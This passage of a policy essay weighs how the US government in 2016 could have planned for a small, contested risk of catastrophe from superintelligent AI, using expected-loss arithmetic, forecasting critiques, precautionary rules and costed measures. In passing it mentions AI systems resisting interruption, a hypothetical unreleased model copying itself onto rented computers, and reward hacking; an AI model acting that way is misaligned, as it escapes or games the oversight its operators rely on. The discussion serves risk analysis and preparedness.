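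She should also choose a method that suits her purpose. Suppose one engineer gives a bridge a 10% chance of collapsing today and another gives it one in a billion. The arithmetic mean is 5%, and the geometric mean is one in 100,000. The second engineer may know something the first doesn't, or he may have made a mistake, and someone about to drive a school bus over the bridge should care a great deal about a possible mistake. The expected number of deaths rises in proportion to the probability of collapse, so if the two engineers are equally likely to be right, the arithmetic mean gives the correct figure. *Average probabilities, not log odds* also recommends the arithmetic mean when a layperson has two experts and doesn't know which to trust.

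By that reasoning, an official in 2022 should have used the mean estimate, 14%, rather than the more familiar median, 5%. But at least 4.5 of the 14 points came from the 9% of respondents who answered 50% or more, and they may have been as careless as some of those who answered zero. One advantage of using the median is that fewer skeptics will reject the calculation at its first step.

### What a small probability is worth

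Let p be the probability of a catastrophe if the government does nothing extra, r the share of that risk that a programme would remove, and L the loss if the catastrophe happens. A programme that costs c is worth its price if

p × r × L > c

For a rough calculation, take the United States in 2016. It had about 320 million people, and American regulators value a life saved at around $10 million, so L is $3.2 quadrillion. Suppose there is a 10% chance that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will arrive within the period that officials are planning for, and a 5% chance that it causes a catastrophe if it does. Then p is 0.5%. These figures are only illustrative, but they aren't far from the answers of the most-cited authors in Müller and Bostrom's survey. Finally, suppose the programme would remove one thousandth of the risk. It is then worth up to

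0.005 × 0.001 × $3.2 quadrillion = $16 billion

If an official thinks p is one in a million, the most it would be worth paying is $3.2 million instead. The table shows the maximum for other values of p.

| Probability of catastrophe | Programme removes 1% of the risk | 0.1% | 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | $160 billion | $16 billion | $160 million |
| 0.01% | $3.2 billion | $320 million | $3.2 million |
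| One in a million | $32 million | $3.2 million | $32,000 |

People argue about p, but r matters just as much and is at least as much of a guess. It could also be negative, meaning that the programme adds risk. A government that announced grave concern about superintelligence might convince a rival that it was about to build one. Safety research might make AI more useful and so speed up its development, and a panel set up to watch for danger might give false reassurance. If a programme has a 60% chance of removing 0.1% of the risk and a 40% chance of adding 0.1%, r averages only 0.02%, and the $16 billion falls to $3.2 billion. At even odds it falls to zero, however large L is.

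Also, p has to be the risk without the programme, which the surveys didn't measure. A researcher who answers 1% because he expects governments to act would give a higher number if he knew they wouldn't. We can calculate the chance that an asteroid will hit if nobody tries to deflect it, but there is no such baseline for AI, because companies have to make their systems somewhat controllable just to sell them.

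L could be too low or too high. It leaves out foreigners and future generations, and counting them would raise it enormously. But regulators get their $10 million figure from what people will pay to avoid small risks to themselves, and nobody could pay $3.2 quadrillion, which is about 170 times what the American economy produced in 2016. The $16 billion also depends on timing. At the time, the White House budget office recommended discounting future benefits at 3% and at 7% a year. If the catastrophe would come in 30 years, $16 billion falls to between $6 billion and $7 billion at 3%, and to about $2 billion at 7%.

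More careful economic models lead to a similar conclusion. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) ask how much a planner who cared about everyone's welfare would pay to avoid extinction caused by AI. They find that even a low probability of extinction justifies large spending on safety, and that if nobody could remove the risk entirely, the planner might prefer not to develop such AI at all. The second result can reverse if there is no limit to how much better off extra wealth can make people, because the chance of enormous wealth may then justify the risk. These results measure the value of avoiding the risk, but not whether a particular programme would reduce it.

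The choice of pooling method can decide whether the programme goes ahead. If the official replaces the 5% in this calculation with the arithmetic mean of 14%, the limit rises from $16 billion to about $45 billion. If she uses the geometric mean, the limit falls to zero and the programme is cancelled, because one researcher's answer of zero makes the geometric mean zero.

### Whether such probabilities mean anything

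Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), computer scientists at Princeton, would reject this calculation before it reached the second line. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue roughly as follows:

1. A government that imposes costs on people owes them a justification that they couldn't reasonably reject.
2. A probability can provide one only if it comes from similar past events, from a sound theory, or from a forecaster with proven skill.
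3. No past event is similar enough to human extinction caused by AI.
4. No theory predicts how AI and its governance will develop.
5. Nobody can demonstrate skill at forecasting an event of this kind.
6. Therefore, probabilities of extinction from AI can't justify costly public policies.

The third premise is about the reference class, the set of similar cases used to estimate a probability. An insurer can estimate a driver's chance of an accident from the records of similar drivers. People have tried to estimate AI risk in a similar way from animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that we can't infer from any of these whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

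A sound theory lets astronomers estimate the risk of an asteroid impact large enough to end civilization, even though nobody has seen one. They have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from their frequency to that of large ones. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how large an impact would darken the sky for long enough to ruin the world's farming. Researchers who estimate the risk from AI have no comparable theory of how AI companies behave.

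That leaves the forecasters' own judgment, which varies widely. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the middle half of the AI specialists put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 between 0.25% and 12%, while three-quarters of the superforecasters put it at 1% or less. Narayanan and Kapoor read the reasons these people gave and found the same sort of speculation anyone might offer. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) takes the danger seriously but says there is no standard method for producing such numbers.

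Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster's record on other questions may not show whether to trust their estimates of rare dangers, because someone could greatly exaggerate those dangers and still have an excellent record. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. F always reports it, but G never gives an answer below 1%, so he exaggerates a one-in-a-million risk ten-thousandfold. If the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, their answers differ on only about 1% of questions, and G's expected penalty on those is tiny. It would take around a hundred million forecasts to show that F is better using a logarithmic score, and around a trillion using the Brier score.

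These numbers are so large partly because the two forecasters answer different questions, so the luck of which questions each one gets affects their scores far more than the difference in skill. If they answered the same questions, about 100,000 would be enough, or about 1,000 if every question concerned an event with a true probability below 1%. An insurance company could plausibly run that test on floods and fires. But Narayanan and Kapoor's point still holds for AI, because a forecaster could be excellent at predicting floods and very bad at predicting superintelligence. Her forecasts of human extinction can't be tested this way, since it can't happen repeatedly.

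They add that the logarithmic score penalizes mistakes unevenly. A forecaster who assigns zero probability to an event that then happens gets an infinite penalty, so an unsure forecaster has a reason to err on the high side.

Forecasters reply that words such as "negligible" and "urgent" are also forecasts, only vaguer. If one person puts the risk at one in a million and another at 10%, they can ask each other what would change their minds. They may find that they disagree about something much nearer, such as whether AI will soon help someone shut down a power grid. If that happens, they learn something about whose view of the world is more accurate. In December 2021, users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave a Russian invasion of Ukraine a 34% chance. By 11 February they had raised it to 70%, and Russia invaded on the 24th. Meanwhile, commentators were publishing confident articles on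 both sides. This is a good argument for writing probabilities down, but invasions have been much more common than extinctions, so it doesn't show that anyone can estimate the risk of extinction.

Officials also have to act on some probability, even if they never write it down. With the value of L used above, turning down a $16 million programme that would remove 0.1% of the risk makes sense only if the chance of catastrophe is below five in a million. A government that turns it down has no better reference class for that estimate than the people who say 10% have for theirs.

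The unreliability of forecasts is therefore a problem for skeptics too, as a reader pointed out in a comment on Narayanan and Kapoor's article. Narayanan and Kapoor write that restricting AI development would probably increase the danger, which is itself a forecast about an unprecedented event. They answer such complaints by arguing that the burden of proof falls on those who want to limit people's freedom, so only they have to justify their numbers. That is fair if the proposal is to ban powerful AI. It is a much weaker argument against paying a few analysts to watch for milestones, which limits nobody's freedom except through the tax that funds it.

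Their objection also doesn't support JASON or the White House, because if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can know that it is negligible. A covering letter's claim that general AI is "very unlikely" within 20 years needs as much justification as a claim that it is likely. Narayanan and Kapoor still want governments to adopt policies that make sense across a range of estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. The reader who commented on their article agreed, but added that these policies should also do some good if the risk is high.

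### Rules that need no agreed probability

A rule that doesn't use probabilities can go wrong in two familiar ways. First, it can repeat the mistake in Pascal's wager. The philosopher Blaise Pascal argued that if there is any chance that God exists, the infinite reward in heaven makes belief the better bet. But the same reasoning supports acting on any large enough promise or threat, including those of a rival god who punishes Pascal's followers. Second, a rule meant to forbid risky actions can end up forbidding every action, since they all carry some risk.

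The first objection applies to expected loss only when L grows without limit. With L at $3.2 quadrillion, removing a thousandth of a one-in-a-million risk justifies spending a few million dollars, and removing a thousandth of a one-in-a-trillion risk justifies spending about three dollars. But suppose L includes everyone who might ever live. If a billion people at a time live on Earth for another billion years, that is roughly 10¹⁶ lives. At $10 million each, removing a thousandth of a one-in-a-trillion risk would justify spending $100 million, and anyone with an alarming enough story could claim the money. This is a good reason to keep L modest, but it doesn't justify ignoring AI, because a 5% chance of disaster is far larger than the chances that make Pascal's wager absurd.

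**Maximin** is the rule of picking the option whose worst outcome is least bad. In 2016, the worst outcome of ignoring superintelligence was extinction. Extinction was also possible if the government watched for milestones and funded research, or if it banned AI research at home and other countries carried on. Because these options shared the same worst outcome, maximin would not have helped the White House choose between them. If a perfectly enforced worldwide ban had been available, maximin might have recommended it whatever its drawbacks. Maximin also fails Pascal's test badly, because it gives a one-in-a-trillion disaster as much weight as a probable one.

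**The precautionary principle** comes in many versions. Under the mild one in the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment, governments shouldn't use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to put off cost-effective measures against serious damage. This version forbids almost nothing, and in 2016 it would have ruled out using experts' lack of agreement about superintelligence as an excuse, without showing what officials should do.

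Stronger versions of the precautionary principle forbid an activity until someone shows that it is safe. Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar who ran the White House's regulatory review office from 2009 to 2012, has argued for years that such a principle is paralyzing. About 35,000 people a year were dying on American roads, and a ban on AI might have delayed cars that crash less often, so the principle would forbid the ban as well as the AI.

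The philosopher Stephen Gardiner tried to defend the idea in 2006 by limiting when it applies. Borrowing from John Rawls, he proposed using maximin only if decision-makers have no reliable probabilities, care little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees, and face unacceptable outcomes under the alternatives. The threats also have to be realistic, which rules out Pascal's rival gods. AI meets the first condition, and the stronger Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is, the more clearly AI meets it. The threat from AI was arguably realistic too, since Russell and other leading researchers had described a mechanism that nobody had refuted.

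But people did care about the potential gains from AI, such as better medicine, so a ban fails the second condition. Less restrictive measures such as monitoring would have preserved nearly all of those gains, but they didn't guarantee survival. Strictly interpreted, Gardiner's principle would therefore not have applied in 2016. It does explain why some critics of AI now want a halt. To justify one under the principle, they would have to show that the world could do without AI's benefits.

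Daniel Steel, another philosopher, proposed in a 2014 book that a precaution should be proportional. He meant that the version of the precautionary principle that justifies it must not also forbid it, and that a government should prefer the less costly of the precautions that pass this test. These conditions answer the objection that the principle forbids everything. If a government's principle is to act against any plausible route to catastrophe, an American ban on AI research fails the first condition, because a less careful country could then plausibly build superintelligence first and cause a catastrophe. A monitoring panel and a research programme pass, unless someone can describe a plausible way for them to cause a disaster. Steel's rule would therefore have favored something close to what the council recommended.

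Sunstein proposes his own principle for catastrophic harm. Regulators should consider the expected loss from a catastrophe even if it is very unlikely, and may pay something extra to avoid it, as people do when they buy insurance. Where they can't assign probabilities, they can give more weight to the worst case, so long as preventing it doesn't cost too much or create equally bad risks. This principle passes both tests because it takes costs into account throughout. In October 2016, it would have required the White House to ask how bad a catastrophe would be and what it would cost to reduce the chance of one, even though most experts expected a long wait.

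**Robust decision making**, which Robert Lempert and others at the RAND Corporation developed in the early 2000s, starts from the options. An analyst lists them, lists a wide range of plausible futures, and works out how each option would do in each future. She then looks for one that does tolerably in nearly all of them, finds out where it fails, and tries to improve it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) takes a similar line, that researchers who can't estimate the probability of extinction can still ask which measures would work under many different conditions. For 2016, a very crude version might look like this:

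| | The danger is negligible | The danger is real and gives warning | The danger is real and comes suddenly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore it | Best result | Officials may miss the warning | Nobody is prepared |
| Monitor progress and fund safety research | Wastes a little money | Best chance of acting in time | Helps only if the research has gone well |
| Ban AI research in the United States | Loses large benefits | May help, if other countries join in | May help, if other countries join in |

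Monitoring and research is the only option that has tolerable results in the first two columns, and it isn't the worst in the third. The method avoids forbidding everything because it compares options with one another. It is more vulnerable to Pascal's wager than it appears, since someone has to judge which futures are probable enough to include. But that is much easier than choosing between 1% and 10%. An official only had to decide whether the danger deserved a column, and in 2016 the arguments and the most-cited authors' answers were enough to justify one.

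The council's technology committee began such an analysis when it argued that fears about superintelligence made almost no difference to the best near-term policies. This claim about robustness can be correct even if nobody knows how likely those fears are to come true. But the committee didn't show how it reached this view, or whether it had considered a future in which general AI arrived by 2030, the earliest date in the council's own footnote.

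## What precautionary planning could have consisted of, and what it would have cost

The White House's best argument for doing little about superintelligence came from the National Science and Technology Council's technology committee, which argued that near-term policy should be "almost exactly the same" whether or not the fears were justified. If the committee was right, officials did not need to decide how likely those fears were to come true.

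### The same-policy argument

Decision theorists call this a dominance argument. One option dominates the others if it does at least as well as any of them however the facts turn out. A commuter who would take the train in both rain and sunshine doesn't need a weather forecast. Let p be the probability that the danger is real, and V the value of a policy in each case. The policy's expected value is

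p × V(if the danger is real) + (1 − p) × V(if it isn't)

If one policy has the highest V in both cases, it has the highest expected value for every p, so there is no need to argue about p.

The committee was right about much of what governments did in 2016. Officials wanted reliable car software and hospital networks that were hard to hack, whether they feared superintelligence or dismissed it. *Bridging the Gap* (Stix and Maas, 2021) makes a similar case to researchers. (Charlotte Stix had coordinated the European Commission's expert group on AI.) The paper borrows an idea from constitutional law, the "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people adopt a policy together without agreeing on the reasons for it. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights is one of its examples.

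Even if a government should do almost the same things whether or not the danger is real, it still has to consider how likely the danger is when deciding on the rest. The owner of a house that will burn down and the owner of a house that won't should buy almost exactly the same things, but only the first needs fire insurance. Suppose a contingency plan costs $1 million and is worth $1 billion if the danger is real, but nothing if it isn't. The government should then write the plan if the probability that the danger is real is above one in a thousand.

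Two policies can also fund the same work at different levels. An official who expected superintelligence and one who didn't would both fund research on how to stop an AI system from resisting interruption, one of the four topics that Bostrom's institute proposed to the White House. This research has some use for warehouse robots, but the official who expected superintelligence would spend far more on it.

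*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) uses robust decision making to look for such differences. It rates abilities a government might need in an AI crisis against a range of invented scenarios. Some abilities are "no-regret", meaning they help in many scenarios without backfiring, while others are insurance against only the worst cases. In a pilot, mobilizing institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most ways of setting priorities, which supports the committee. But unlike the milder scenarios, those that threatened human existence also required the ability to contain computing power, AI models and the infrastructure they run on. The pilot rated only 13 of 65 abilities, so its rankings mean little. Still, it suggests where a government that had planned only for ordinary harms might find a gap.

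### What governments could have done

In 2015 the federal government spent about $1.1 billion on unclassified AI research, and the council expected $1.2 billion for 2016. The table compares the cost of seven possible measures with the 2015 figure. The amount for safety research comes from a proposal made at the time. The other costs are rough guesses that assume $200,000 a year per employee.

| Measure | Cost a year | Share of $1.1 billion | Useful if the risk was nil? |
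|---|---|---|---|
| Entry in a national risk register | Under $100,000 | Under 0.01% | Hardly |
| Contingency plan | $1 million | 0.1% | Partly |
| Tracking the computing power used in training | $2 million | 0.2% | Yes, for trade and industrial policy |
| Technical staff | $5 million | 0.5% | Yes |
| Incident reporting | $10 million | 0.9% | Yes |
| Safety research | $55 million | 5% | Mostly |
| Licensing | $20 million for the regulator, possibly billions for everyone else | 2% | No |

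An entry in a risk register requires little more than the time it takes to write, but it gives some department the job of thinking about the risk. In a public response to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Request for Information on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Bostrom's institute asked for something close to this when it proposed that the council's AI subcommittee work with groups that already did risk assessment and horizon scanning.

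Britain has published a national risk register since 2008, but AI did not get an entry until 2023, when it was listed as a chronic problem rather than a possible emergency. According to Mengesha and colleagues, the assessment behind the register leaves out emerging risks more than two years away and anything with less than a 1-in-100,000 chance of happening in a year. Under a rule like that, an official in 2016 who was certain that AI would cause a catastrophe in 2040 couldn't have listed it.

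Mengesha and colleagues imagine an unreleased AI model that copies itself onto rented computers. A contingency plan for this could begin as a list of questions, such as who would notice, which agency would take charge, and whether that agency would have the legal power to order a shutdown. Five officials could have answered these questions in 2016, and many of the answers would also have served for a large cyberattack. For the technical part of such a plan, the AAAI suggested software that would detect dangerous behavior in an AI system and safely shut it down. No government published a plan for losing control of advanced AI before 2023.

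Bill Hibbard, who later criticized the White House report, suggested in his response that powerful AI systems could be found by their use of energy, chips and network bandwidth. He worried that companies would use AI to manipulate hundreds of millions of people, so his proposal made sense even if superintelligence was impossible. *Artificial General Intelligence* (Duettmann, 2017) reports on a workshop that August where AI researchers and policy specialists discussed limits on advanced AI. It describes hardware as relatively easy to monitor and many limits on software as hard to enforce.

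OpenAI published its estimates of training compute in 2018, so a few government analysts could have attempted similar estimates. No government made them systematically before 2023. They would have been useful for the United States' October 2022 restrictions on exports of advanced chips to China.

The AAAI and X (formerly Google X) asked for more technical expertise in government. The council agreed, and told agencies to make sure they had enough technical "seats at the table". The main difficulty was hiring, since companies often paid AI specialists far more than the government could. Congress created a National AI Initiative Office, which opened in January 2021 to coordinate federal work on AI.

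One respondent wanted an industry forum that would collect lessons from AI failures. The council had noticed that airlines had ways to share incident data but that there was no comparable system for cars, where only fatal accidents were consistently recorded. In June 2021 the American road safety regulator ordered companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems. Its aim was road safety, but incident reports also matter for larger risks. If Rodney Brooks was right that people would meet many annoying machines before a dangerous one, officials needed reports of those earlier problems.

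The Future of Life Institute proposed that funders put at least 5% of their AI money into making systems robust, understandable, safe and aligned with human values. For the federal government, that would have been $55 million a year. By the expected-loss calculation, if a year of this spending removed a thousandth of the risk, it would have been worth the money at any probability of catastrophe above about 1 in 60,000. Most of the research would also have helped engineers with ordinary products. But a quota gives researchers a reason to relabel existing work as safety work, and few people in 2016 specialized in the hardest questions.

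The Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched* (2015) announced grants from private donors, including $1.5 million for a research center under Bostrom. The whole program equaled 1% of one year's federal spending on AI research.

The government accepted the idea of safety research but not the quota. A federal research plan published alongside the White House report discussed long-term safety, including machines that rewrite their own software, but set no budget for the work. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, began funding work on explaining the decisions of AI systems in 2017. The National Science Foundation announced a $20 million programme on safe learning systems in early 2023, funded partly with private money.

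Licensing would have cost far more than anything else on the list. A hundred regulators would have cost only $20 million, but companies and their customers would have paid for any delay. If AI was about to add 0.1% to American output, a one-year delay would have cost about $19 billion, 17 times the federal AI research budget. No government licensed the development of general AI systems before 2023.

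The people most worried about superintelligence didn't want licensing either. Bostrom's institute called regulation on these grounds "extremely premature and undesirable", and MIRI recommended against broad intervention. They mainly wanted research, which helps to explain why MIRI, after warning about superintelligence for more than a decade, described the White House report as "very promising". MIRI quoted the "almost exactly the same" passage in full without objecting to it. But the plan was mostly a list of recommendations, and few of them came with funding.

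### Waiting for better evidence

A government that hears a warning about a new technology can act now or wait until it knows more. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), which 96 experts wrote under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls this an "evidence dilemma". Measures based on thin evidence may prove ineffective or unnecessary, but by the time strong evidence arrives it may be too late to act. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that acting too early can entrench measures that don't work.

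The severity of the dilemma depends largely on how long preparation takes. Suppose a danger has a 5% chance of being real, and an unprepared country would lose $1,000 billion if it is. Full preparation costs $30 billion and prevents the loss. If the danger is real, a clear warning will come five years before the loss. The table gives the expected cost of four policies in billions of dollars.

| Policy | If preparation takes 2 years | If preparation takes 10 years |
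|---|---|---|
| Never prepare | 50 | 50 |
| Prepare fully now | 30 | 30 |
| Wait for the warning, then prepare | 1.5 | 51.5 |
| Do the slow groundwork now and finish after the warning | 5.3 | 5.3 |

Waiting is the best policy if preparation takes two years, because there is only a 5% chance of having to spend the $30 billion, but it is the worst if preparation takes ten years, because a country that gets the warning pays for the preparation and still suffers the loss. The last row assumes that $4 billion of early groundwork lets a country finish within five years, leaving $26 billion to spend only if the warning comes. An official who doesn't know how long preparation takes should choose the groundwork unless she is more than about 92% sure that preparation is quick.

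The same figures give the value of a warning. Without one, the country's best option is to prepare now, at a cost of $30 billion. If preparation is quick, waiting for a warning cuts the expected cost to $1.5 billion, so the warning is worth $28.5 billion. If preparation takes ten years and nobody has done the groundwork, the warning is worth nothing. Watching for milestones is therefore a good policy only if the government can act in time after seeing one.

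President Obama seems to have assumed that there would be time. In a Wired interview that MIRI quoted, he said it was somewhat prudent to think about benchmarks that would show general intelligence developing. If it came over three or five decades, he said, later generations "are going to be able to see it coming and figure it out". Waiting for warning signs works if people can then figure out a response quickly.

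Researchers told the council that major advances in computer science had taken 15 years or more to get from the laboratory to industrial maturity. The council used this to argue for steady funding, but it also applies to methods of controlling AI. If general AI might arrive in 2036, just after the 20 years in the covering letter, research that needed 15 years had to begin by 2021. If it might arrive in 2030, the earliest date in the council's footnote, that research had to begin by 2015.

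Governments can make some kinds of preparation quickly. The British government announced a £100 million AI taskforce in April 2023 and had turned it into a permanent safety institute by November. A country that can build an institution in seven months loses little by waiting. But the new institute still had to rely on whatever safety research already existed.

Early research can also be wasted. Stix and Maas consider the objection that future AI systems may differ so much from today's that it is better to wait. They reply that current work may stay useful for longer than people assume, which is reasonable but hard to prove in advance. The record is mixed. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* discussed reward hacking, in which a system games its objective instead of doing what its designers wanted, in 2016, and researchers still study it. By contrast, MIRI's leaders concluded in 2020 that the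 research programme they had begun three years earlier had largely failed.

Groundwork also saves little if warnings are unreliable. If the warning in the example came only half the time, the expected cost of the groundwork policy would rise from $5.3 billion to $29.7 billion, barely less than preparing in full. How much a government should do in advance therefore depends partly on whether a dangerous system would show warning signs in time, which Brooks and Bostrom disagree about.

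The 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* mentions early warning systems as a partial answer to the dilemma. Some of these systems link particular evidence of danger to a particular response, so nobody has to predict when the danger will come. People can still disagree about whether the evidence has appeared, and Mengesha and colleagues warn that such disputes can block action. The council had half of such a system in 2016. It had listed milestones but hadn't decided what the government would do when one was reached, so officials had no planned response when GPT-3 showed signs of transfer learning in 2020.

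### Asteroids and influenza

Governments were already paying to prepare for some very unlikely disasters. An asteroid a kilometer or more across hits the Earth about once in half a million years. By 2016 astronomers had found more than 90% of the asteroids that large that come near the Earth, none of which was going to hit it in the next century. NASA still had $50 million that year for finding asteroids and planning a defense, nearly the same amount as the Future of Life Institute's 5%. In September 2022 NASA crashed a spacecraft into a small asteroid and shortened its orbit around a larger one by about half an hour.

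So the American government didn't usually treat a low probability as a reason to spend nothing. The comparison with asteroids is weaker as an argument for any particular AI programme. A telescope can show that a given asteroid will miss, and each one it finds leaves fewer unknown asteroids to worry about, whereas no instrument could have given officials the same assurance about superintelligence. Engineers also understood roughly how to deflect an asteroid. And asteroids don't respond to policy, whereas companies could profit from building AI, and a government's warnings about its dangers could have prompted another country to build a more powerful system.

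Pandemics are more like AI in one way, because planners don't know which disease will come. In 2005 President George W. Bush asked Congress for $7.1 billion to prepare for pandemic influenza, more than six times what the government spent on AI research a decade later. But influenza pandemics had killed large numbers of people in 1918, 1957 and 1968, which made the threat hard to dismiss as science fiction, while officials had no such history for AI.

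Planning for pandemics also went wrong. Influenza topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the preparations didn't allow for people without symptoms spreading COVID-19. American planners had a similar problem, since 12 of their 15 national scenarios were about terrorism. An AI plan written in 2016 might well have focused on a robot or a game-playing program and missed the chatbot. Mengesha and colleagues therefore advise governments to prepare abilities that are useful in many scenarios, such as quickly finding out who is running a system and stopping it.

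### What it costs to act too early

In 1976 a soldier at Fort Dix, New Jersey, died of swine flu, and President Gerald Ford announced a campaign to vaccinate every American. About 45 million people were vaccinated before the government stopped the campaign in December. The epidemic never came, but several hundred people who had the vaccine developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, which can cause paralysis, and the episode damaged trust in vaccination. Albert Sabin, who had developed the oral polio vaccine, had urged the government to stockpile the vaccine and wait for signs that the disease was spreading. Under his plan, a false alarm would have cost money but wouldn't have harmed anyone. AI safety research and contingency plans are like the stockpile in this respect, while licensing is closer to mass vaccination because it can do harm even if the danger never comes.

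Licensing could also have protected the largest companies from competition. The Application Developers Alliance, a trade group, told the White House that premature rules would hurt small firms most and leave only the biggest able to compete. The group represented companies that wanted little regulation, but it was probably right about this, because a large company can spread its legal costs over many more sales. Established firms can then become the strongest defenders of a rule that no longer serves its purpose.

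Early rules may also cover the wrong technology. In April 2021 the European Commission proposed an AI law that sorted systems by their intended use, such as hiring or policing. The draft had no specific rules for models without a single intended use, though GPT-3 was already almost a year old, and legislators had to add them later. Officials drafting a license in 2016 would have known even less about what to cover. Participants at Duettmann's workshop discussed sorting AI systems into green, yellow and red levels, with red for advanced hardware and programs that improve themselves. Today's language models began as programs for predicting text, which few people in 2017 would have put in the red category.

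Planning would also have taken up senior officials' time. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, a coalition of more than 200 American organizations, asked the White House to make protecting people from biased automated decisions a vital part of its research agenda. Those people were already being harmed, and time spent on superintelligence would have left officials less time to help them. Stix and Maas think people exaggerate such tradeoffs, and warn that groups competing for officials' attention may discredit one another. They are right about money at this scale, since paying five people to write a contingency plan would hardly have delayed work on bias. They are less convincing about the attention of ministers and presidents, who can take up only a few causes at a time.

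Official alarm might have made the danger worse. MIRI and the Future of Life Institute told the White House that developers who feared losing a race would cut corners on safety. Experts at Duettmann's workshop raised arguments for and against delaying general AI. Delay would give safety researchers more time, but hardware would be more powerful when general AI arrived, which could make the final jump more sudden. A government that couldn't tell which was better had good reason to avoid large interventions, but it could still pay for research. In July 2017, nine months after the White House had played down superintelligence, China published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. Countries therefore didn't need official alarm to start competing, though alarm would probably have made them compete harder.
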